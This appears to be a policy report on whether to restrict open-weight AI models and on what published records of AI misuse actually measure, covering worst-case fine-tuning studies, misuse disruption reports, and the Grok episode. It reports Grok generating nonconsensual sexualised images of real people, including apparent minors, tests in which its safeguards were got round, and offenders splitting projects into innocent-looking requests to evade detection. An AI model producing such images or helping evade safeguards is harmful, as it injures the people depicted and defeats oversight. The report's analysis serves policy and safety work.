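There is evidence of actual harm in one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This evidence supports restriction, and supporters of open release cannot call the harm hypothetical. They can reply that it comes from a particular kind of image model and is no reason to restrict a language model that helps a hospital summarise its notes.

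### The industry letter of July 2026

The letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 argues for release. Well over 100 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, and that Anthropic did not sign.

Most of the letter is about economics. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without paying to train their own. They can use small, specialised models for everyday tasks and pay for the most powerful ones only when a problem needs them. Customers can keep control of their data and change suppliers. Competition among model developers also spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices.

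The rest concerns security. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses that one company would miss. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

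The economic case for release is strong, and even Anthropic accepts much of it. The security case depends on a comparison with open-source software that is only partly apt. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source web server, the users in danger can protect themselves by installing the repair. An open model that helps with cyberattacks endangers people other than those running it, and a repaired version does not protect them from an attacker who keeps the old one.

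Defenders need capable models, but some can get them through trusted-access programmes like the one for Mythos. Open weights are more useful to defenders who cannot send confidential data to an outside company or who lack a provider's approval. They also help attackers, who can use them without getting approval or sharing data with a provider.

Both sides have money at stake. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell more when thousands of organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which ones are wrong.

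### The marginal-risk framework

The letter does not explain how to tell whether an open model caused a harm that would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a method in February 2024. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps, from naming the threat to stating the assumptions. They tried it on two examples:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
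|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do it, and how? | Hackers, criminal groups and states looking for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editing and older face-swapping tools already produce such images |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the tools are widespread |
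| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, many made by people with no special skill |
| 5. How easily can new defences cope? | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

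They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The developer cannot withdraw the model in either case, so that fact alone cannot settle how dangerous a release is. Six of the seven earlier studies they reviewed were incomplete by this standard. Such a study may still be right about the danger, but it does not by itself show that open models increase it.

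The paper acknowledges that its framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

The framework is still useful, but its conclusion about software flaws predates Anthropic's Mythos and is now out of date. Open models trail the leading hosted models closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.AI in June 2026, matched the performance on cyber tasks of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

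An analyst today would have to answer step 4 differently and closely examine the assumption in step 6. The added risk could still be low if defenders use their few months' lead to find and fix flaws before an open model catches up. But many small organisations are slow to install fixes, so they may be no safer by then.

### The advice to monitor

In July 2024 the US government adopted a similar approach. Responding to an order from President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict those then available (NTIA 2024). It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule out future restrictions.

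NTIA recommended a cycle in which officials would collect evidence about models and their uses, compare it with thresholds chosen for each risk, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. An early ban would have interrupted this cycle, because researchers could not have learned from models that nobody was allowed to publish. NTIA also warned against relying on size to decide which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did better on a number of tests than an older model with 70 billion.

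An open-weight release is permanent, so NTIA advised the government to monitor abilities early by testing the leading closed models, whose abilities open models would probably gain later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and said restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model.

The lag between closed and open models in cyber abilities has since become shorter. Suppose that officials need three months to test a new closed model and another three to agree on a rule. They would finish in time if open models were ten months behind, but not if they were four months behind. A government that wants to rely on monitoring now has to prepare its response before it sees the evidence.

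Testing has improved since 2024, when NTIA said that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since assessed several Chinese open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. It also pointed out that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

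### The case for testing first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the industry letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks are those of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. His other proposals, on chips and copying models through their outputs, concern competition with China more than release.

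Amodei disagreed with the letter about who gains from wide access. He thought it was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions, including whether open models pose a greater risk at all.

Tests can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine. A regulator would need evidence about both before deciding whether defenders would gain. It would also have to decide which test results should stop a release, which Amodei did not specify. Even so, requiring tests is much less restrictive than a ban, and it leaves open whether a model should be released.

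Few developers of open models now run evaluations suited to open weights. In a 2026 study for the RAND Corporation, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their evaluation criteria, and most met none. Some of the 37 may have been too weak to be dangerous, so the result does not show that the other 36 were unsafe.

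The most important of these is a worst-case test, in which the developer checks what the model could do after a hostile user modified it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports that these tests are uncommon, and that researchers do not yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. (Casper is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.) If the law required these tests now, regulators would therefore have to allow for large errors in the results.

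### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

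The Chinese developer Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

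Staging gives the developer time to discover a problem while it can still withdraw the model. It reduces the risk of the final release only if what happens in the earlier stages can change the plan. Restricted downloads can also leak, as LLaMA's weights did, and a single leak would turn a limited release into a full one. The middle tier is therefore safest when outsiders use the model on the developer's computers, though that prevents some of the research that requires the weights.

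The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Oslo negotiations did on governments that wanted to keep a type of cluster munition. Those governments could cite years of use, but the developer of a new model has only test results, so a strict demand for proof of safety could keep a capable model closed indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

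Better safeguards could change this. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, models whose developers removed hazardous material from the training data resist later misuse much better than models that learned it and were then trained to refuse. This is the most promising route to in-principle safety for open weights, but a model may still be able to use dangerous information it never learned if somebody supplies it. It is also hard to remove knowledge of how to attack a computer without removing knowledge of how to defend one.

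### gpt-oss and the problem of small steps

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is the best-documented example of a marginal-risk assessment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could modify the model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

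In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and they never released the modified versions. These versions generally scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models tested, but on most tests some existing open model already did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI released it.

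The team did not modify the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. But comparing an open model with a hosted one by score alone understates the open model's risk. If both get the same score, the open model is more dangerous, because nobody can detect an attacker using it or cut that person off.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine its methods. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for a High rating. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them.

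Comparing each release only with the models already available can let risk rise in small steps, as in the earlier example of ten releases that each added 5% to the harm. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI first asked about an absolute limit, so it did not rely only on the comparison with other open models. But a limit that outsiders cannot see is hard to enforce, because they cannot tell whether it has moved. OpenAI's definition of High also refers to help beyond what a novice could otherwise get. If that baseline includes help from last year's open models, the limit will rise as open models improve.

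*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. A government that wants to set an overall limit needs the first comparison.

Companies can also use a comparison with existing models as an excuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company weakens its precautions, many others may follow, each arguing that its own change adds no risk. Some risks would rise even if every model were equally capable. If a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the number of victims will grow with the number of users.

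The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a similar problem. It recommends lighter measures for open models well below the closed frontier. As closed models improve, an open model will move into this category without becoming any less useful to an attacker. That is reasonable if defenders have used the better closed models to protect themselves by then, but a regulator should check that they have.

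### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Waiting for evidence of harm leads to greater losses when a release is permanent. Suppose misuse of a hosted model costs victims $10 million a month. If the provider notices and stops it after three months, the total loss is $30 million. If the same misuse of an open model continues for five years, until better defences end it, the loss is $600 million. A government that demands the same evidence in both cases accepts a loss 20 times as large from the open model.

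The evidence also arrives more slowly, because the developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it. The provider of a hosted model may notice thousands of suspicious requests before anybody is hurt. With an open model, the first sign may be the attack itself, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

Waiting can still be sensible for harms that grow gradually. If each new model makes fraud slightly easier, a government can use the losses from this year's models to decide whether to restrict next year's. NTIA expected to learn this way. The approach fails for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens, because the model would already be public.

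A broader definition of "demonstrated" would remove much of the disagreement. Evidence could include misuse that providers have detected on hosted models and results from realistic tests, as well as injuries and losses that open models have caused. Closed models usually reach a capability first, so the first two kinds of evidence would often be available before the open release. The letter does not define the term, so its signatories could accept the broader definition and still object to rules based on speculation, although this would mean that a restriction might come before anyone had been hurt.

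### Who pays for a mistaken restriction

A government that restricts a harmless model mainly harms people who cannot easily replace it. A large bank can buy a hosted service or train its own model, but a small hospital that needs to keep records on its own computers may have no good alternative. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that scientists mostly need the weights when they adapt a model to a specialised task or study how it works inside. A restriction would therefore most hinder some of the research that could make models safer.

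In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks (2025) argues that the drawbacks of restricting open models get too little attention. He warns of a "new form of digital feudalism", in which only paying customers can use the most capable models, and only on the owner's terms. He observes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later. If every developer follows that rule, users of open models will always have the second-best technology.

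The people harmed by a mistaken release have no say in the decision and may never have used the model or gained anything from it. The developer gains customers and prestige from a release but bears little of the harm, so it has too little reason to be careful. Rivals with closed models have the opposite incentive, because they gain from restrictions on open release whether or not those restrictions make anybody safer.

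A restriction is easier to reverse than a release, but some of its effects are permanent. A start-up that closes for lack of a suitable model will not reopen when the rule changes, and customers who have moved to a foreign supplier may not come back. The length of the delay also matters. Suppose an open model would be worth $50 million a month to its users, and a dangerous release would cause $30 billion of harm. A two-week test costs about $25 million in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing that harm is more than about 1 in 1,200. A six-month delay costs $300 million, so the chance would have to be more than 1 in 100. These invented figures show why one can support a short mandatory test and still oppose a long ban.

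### Kimi K3 and policy in late 2026

The debate became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. CAISI and UK AISI tested its cyber abilities. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights.

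In these results, Kimi K3 was a clear advance over earlier open models but well behind the best closed ones, so the conclusion depends on which group it is compared with. CAISI described the findings as preliminary. It had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the gap between them and Kimi K3 does not show how much help a member of the public could have got from each model.

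*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Trump administration officials discussed responding with limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have restricted American access to their technology. None of these measures could recall a model that people had already downloaded. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on the list for allegedly copying American models.

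The administration has gone further in testing closed models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open models might have to undergo it later if they make a breakthrough. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

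The review therefore covers only closed models, even though open ones cannot be withdrawn once released. A reasonable defence of exempting open models is that tests of the best closed models show what open ones will be able to do a few months later. But those tests do not show how well a particular open model's safeguards will hold or what it could do once modified. If the government waits to review open models until one has made a breakthrough, that model's weights may already be public.

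At the start of December 2026, no US federal law required developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Because developers cannot monitor an open model after release, the code emphasises safeguards beforehand and clear information for people who build on the model.

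China has mostly supported open release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they focus on matters such as content control and intellectual property rather than dangerous capabilities. The export controls China proposed in October exempt technology that is already public. Chinese experts have shown more concern about misuse. TC260, a national standards body, has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and on how to disclose risks. The framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI goes further by treating worst-case tests as a necessary step before an open release, but it is not binding and does not represent the government's position.

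Amodei wrote that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, because anyone can download a model from a country that does not require testing. He thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since they would threaten China too. Under its framework, Z.AI would suspend the release of any model that crossed its red line for biological threats, so at least one leading developer in both the United States and China now supports testing for that danger before release.

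## What the records of AI misuse measure

Calculating a misuse rate requires a count of harmful uses and a count of all uses, and no major AI developer has published both. Companies describe selected cases, and some publish totals of banned accounts or of reports to child-protection bodies. Outsiders count news stories and illegal images. These counts cover things too different to add together sensibly, and most of them could rise or fall without any change in how often people misuse AI.

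### Cases that companies choose to publish

The most detailed accounts of misuse come from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, spying and attempts to develop weapons. Some had already done serious damage. One group, whose methods matched those of Russian state hackers, broke into a North African government agency and took more than 300,000 national identity records. In another case, criminals stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company.

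Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The cases show that people have used hosted models in serious crimes, but not how often. Anthropic also tries to estimate how much harm AI added in the hacking cases, by asking whether it made the attackers faster or let them reach more victims. This is the right question, but investigators cannot see what the same attackers would have done without AI.

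OpenAI disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to charm Indonesian men into sending money. The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. OpenAI also found that some AI-written propaganda posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some accounts were more popular.

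Google has a little more evidence from outside its own product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google saw propagandists ask for help with articles and other material but had not found the results in circulation, so a count of those requests would measure attempts.

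### Banned accounts and reports of child abuse

The figures for enforcement are larger. The table shows the half-years for which this report has figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI sends its child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

| Period | Accounts banned by Anthropic | OpenAI reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
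| January–June 2024 | – | 947 |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | – |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 75,027 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | – |
| January–June 2026 | – | 126,597 |

A banned account is not necessarily a case of misuse. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, Anthropic also acts against users who break its commercial terms or connect from countries it does not serve. One person can open many accounts, and a criminal can use someone else's. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim.

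Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts with these figures, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from them. Readers also cannot tell why bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. Misuse, Anthropic's detection methods, or the number of people opening fake accounts in bulk may have changed.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. These are shares of a known total, but that total includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part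 of the rise.

Most of these users were still preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Some of the preparation would not have led to a successful attack. The risk score includes potential damage, so a high score does not mean anyone was hurt.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose about 80-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over a similar period. Reports per weekly user therefore rose about 20-fold, more likely because OpenAI found more child sexual abuse material than because the misuse rate rose that much. OpenAI said that it had expanded its capacity to review reports and had added more ways to upload images. It also says that it may submit several reports about the same user or image.

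OpenAI's reports cover uploads as well as requests, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, so many may concern existing photographs not made by AI. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI reported 74,559 pieces of content, while Anthropic (2025) reported 613. Anthropic's figure comes from matching uploads against known abuse images, and Claude, unlike ChatGPT, does not generate images, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT is 120 times as dangerous as Claude.

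A company can use its own logs to publish something much closer to a rate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which meant more than a million people a week. Fraud is harder to measure because a scammer's request for a friendly message looks much like anyone else's. But OpenAI could still publish an estimate of it, which would be more useful than a total without a denominator even if the margin of error were wide.

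### Counts by outsiders

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. An incident may be a single wrongful arrest or a product that harmed thousands of people. The database doesn't record total AI use, and it misses harms that no journalist or member of the public reports. It is good for discovering what kinds of things go wrong, which was its original purpose.

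The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has a more definite count, because each image it confirms as illegal is a completed harm. Its analysts examine images and videos of suspected child sexual abuse that they find online or that the public reports, and decide whether they are illegal under British law. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* puts the IWF's count of AI-generated material at more than 8,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the year before. The figure probably refers to individual images and videos, since the IWF confirmed only 245 reports in all of 2024, containing 7,644 images.

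Even so, the count is a minimum. Analysts cannot see pictures that offenders keep to themselves or exchange privately, and as image models improve, analysts will more often mistake a synthetic picture for a photograph. The foundation also cannot know how many harmless pictures the same models produced.

A few researchers have measured a share of all use. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. Automated filters marked more than 10% of the users' messages as toxic. This is a true share, but it measures toxicity rather than misuse. Much of what such filters flag is harmless sexual fiction or bad language, and they may miss a polite request for a phishing email. People who want free, anonymous access to a chatbot are also unlikely to be typical users.

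### Grok and the undressed photographs

The best public evidence about how people used an AI product comes from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the original picture. Outsiders could therefore count both the sexualised images and all the other images the Grok account posted.

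Four sets of researchers did so. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed posts mentioning Grok. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, tracked Grok's account for a day. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated a total for the peak of the episode.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
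|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Images linked to 50,000 posts, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | Images over 24 hours, 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over 11 days | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised; about 23,000 appeared to show children |

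The totals work out to roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 sexualised images a day, which are fairly close given that the groups used different definitions and dates. CCDH counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women, so its share should be higher than the newspaper's.

None of these figures is exactly a misuse rate. CCDH used an AI model to help sort the images and did not examine the requests behind them, so its total of 3 million includes images of invented people and of users who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit. The counts also leave out images made privately in Grok's separate app. But even if only a tenth of CCDH's total showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

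The New York Times found that Grok had posted only about 310,000 images in the nine days before it posted the 4.4 million. The first estimates already put sexualised pictures at about half of the output, so the growth in harm seems to have come mainly from wider use. Oh's comparison gives some idea of the marginal risk, since the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour during the same day. Undressing software had existed for years, but Grok made it available to hundreds of millions of people at no charge.

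### How X and governments responded

X first blamed users, warning that anyone "prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X promised to stop Grok "undressing" real people wherever this was illegal.

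By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It called X's new measures a "welcome development" but continued the investigation (Ofcom, 2026). Britain's data protection regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations.

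The new safeguards often failed at first. In mid-January Reuters reporters gave Grok 55 requests to alter photographs of themselves or colleagues, often adding that the person had not consented, and it produced sexualised images for 45. Later that month it did so for 29 of 43 requests. These figures measure how often the safeguards failed in tests, not how often ordinary users were still making such images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

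Ofcom's case was still open in October 2026, although the regulator had begun to decide whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom could investigate images shared on X, because the Act treats them like any other post. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making the same images. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* adds that a chatbot can fall outside the Act if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

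### Laws on "nudify" tools

"Nudify" software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Lawmakers began by punishing the people who used it. In 2024, Britain made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, and a further law against creating them or asking someone else to took effect in February 2026. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish them and gave platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim's request.

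Britain and the EU then moved to ban the tools themselves. In December 2025, just before the Grok episode, the British government announced that it would ban creating and supplying nudification tools, and it used its Crime and Policing Bill to do so. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add nudifying systems to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and in May it reached a provisional deal with the member states that included a ban. The Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against generating nudified images.

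American federal law still concentrates on publishers and platforms. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who made the images. San Francisco's city attorney had already gone further in 2024 by suing the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. Several of the sites closed. California also lets victims sue companies that knowingly help such websites operate.

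The main argument for restricting the tools is that their users are hard to punish. Many are anonymous, and a victim may not know who made an image or even that it exists. The police could not investigate hundreds of thousands of people, but X could change the product for everyone. Punishment also comes after the image has spread, when nobody can reliably remove every copy.

A ban on a dedicated nudify app also deprives careful users of very little, since almost nobody has a good use for one. Banning Grok's image editor would deprive them of more, because people also use it to restore old photographs and make jokes. The Parliament's exemption sensibly lets a company keep its editor if it can prevent the harmful use. The exemption also makes deployment-practice safety part of the legal test, provided that regulators judge "effective" by what users manage to do with the product rather than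 by the company's description of its filters.

These laws are among the clearest examples of restricting AI after observed misuse. Lawmakers acted without a precise misuse rate because they had millions of public images, identifiable victims and a function with few benefits. No plausible figure for total uses would have changed their minds. The laws will do less to stop people who already have undressing software on their own computers.

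### What nobody sees on open models

Developers cannot monitor the use of their open-weight models, and tracing an attack to a particular model is difficult. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that users can disable watermarks and keep no record of their use. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument is hard to dispute.

When evidence of such use does appear, it is often by accident. OpenAI banned someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model only because the same person later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The reports also suggested that the wider effort relied on Chinese models running on local machines.

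Investigators can sometimes infer from an attack that AI was used. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication. Their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which convinced Google that an AI model had helped to write it. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but could not identify it. Researchers cannot count an incident like this as misuse of either an open or a hosted model.

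Unequal detection could greatly distort the figures. Suppose that people misuse a hosted model and an open model 1,000 times each, and that investigators detect 60% of the cases on the hosted model but trace only 1% of those on the open one. The record would show 600 cases against 10, and the open model would look 60 times safer. Anyone who argues that open models have a good record therefore has to explain how misuse would have been detected.

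The missing evidence also does not show that misuse of open models is common. Most people use hosted products, which are easier to run and usually more capable, and many criminals probably do the same. Even Chinese propagandists whom OpenAI caught in 2026 were using ChatGPT. The fairest comparisons start with the harm and trace it back to the tool. The IWF, for example, counts abusive images regardless of which model made them. This method is probably one reason the evidence against open image models is so much stronger than the evidence against open language models, because abusive pictures in circulation are often recognisable as AI-made, while a fraudulent email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

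### Errors in both directions

Published counts of AI misuse are too low when misuse goes undetected. Skilled offenders are the most likely to avoid detection, because they can divide a project into innocent-looking requests or spread it across several companies' models. The counts are also too high as a measure of harm, because they include failed scams and malware that never worked. Some of the successful crimes would have happened anyway, as the campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently did after ChatGPT refused to help.

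These errors do not cancel out predictably. Suppose a provider records 1,000 attempted frauds in a year, one attempt in five succeeds, and three-quarters of the successes would have happened without AI. If the provider detects half of all attempts, there were 2,000 attempts and 400 successful frauds, of which AI added 100. If it detects only one in 50, there were 50,000 attempts and AI added 2,500 frauds. The same published count could therefore be ten times the number of frauds AI added or less than half of it, depending on the detection rate, which no company publishes.

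Companies also choose what to report. A developer looks vigilant when it exposes foreign spies, but it has less reason to publicise the ordinary fraud it failed to stop. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. One opposed the data centres that OpenAI needs, and the other was linked to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. The findings may be accurate, but OpenAI had an unusually strong interest in publishing them.

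Anthropic reported in September 2026 that none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, except for one case of illicit copying. The company credits its safeguards in cybersecurity, and it may be right. But Mythos was available only to selected users, and Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Few known cases over a short period are weak evidence of safety, especially when only the company selling the model can search its logs.

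## What evidence would settle a dispute

People who disagree about restricting a capability may disagree about the facts, about how much risk is acceptable, or about who has to prove what. Evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, such as how many cluster bomblets fail to explode or whether an AI model helps a novice produce a virus. It cannot settle how many injuries to accept in return for a military advantage, though it sometimes makes disagreement about acceptable risk irrelevant. Lawmakers with very different ideas of acceptable risk could all vote to ban "nudify" apps, because the harm was so large and the benefits so small.

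The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose that officials will accept a failure rate of up to 2%, and that an army tests 300 bomblets and finds three duds. The best estimate is 1%, but the test is too small to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, and it doesn't show that the rate is above 2% either. An official who requires proof of safety will ban the bomblet, and one who requires proof of harm will permit it, although they agree about both the limit and the data. A larger test would probably end their dispute. If nobody can afford one, they have to decide whether it would be worse to ban a bomblet that meets the limit or to permit one that doesn't.

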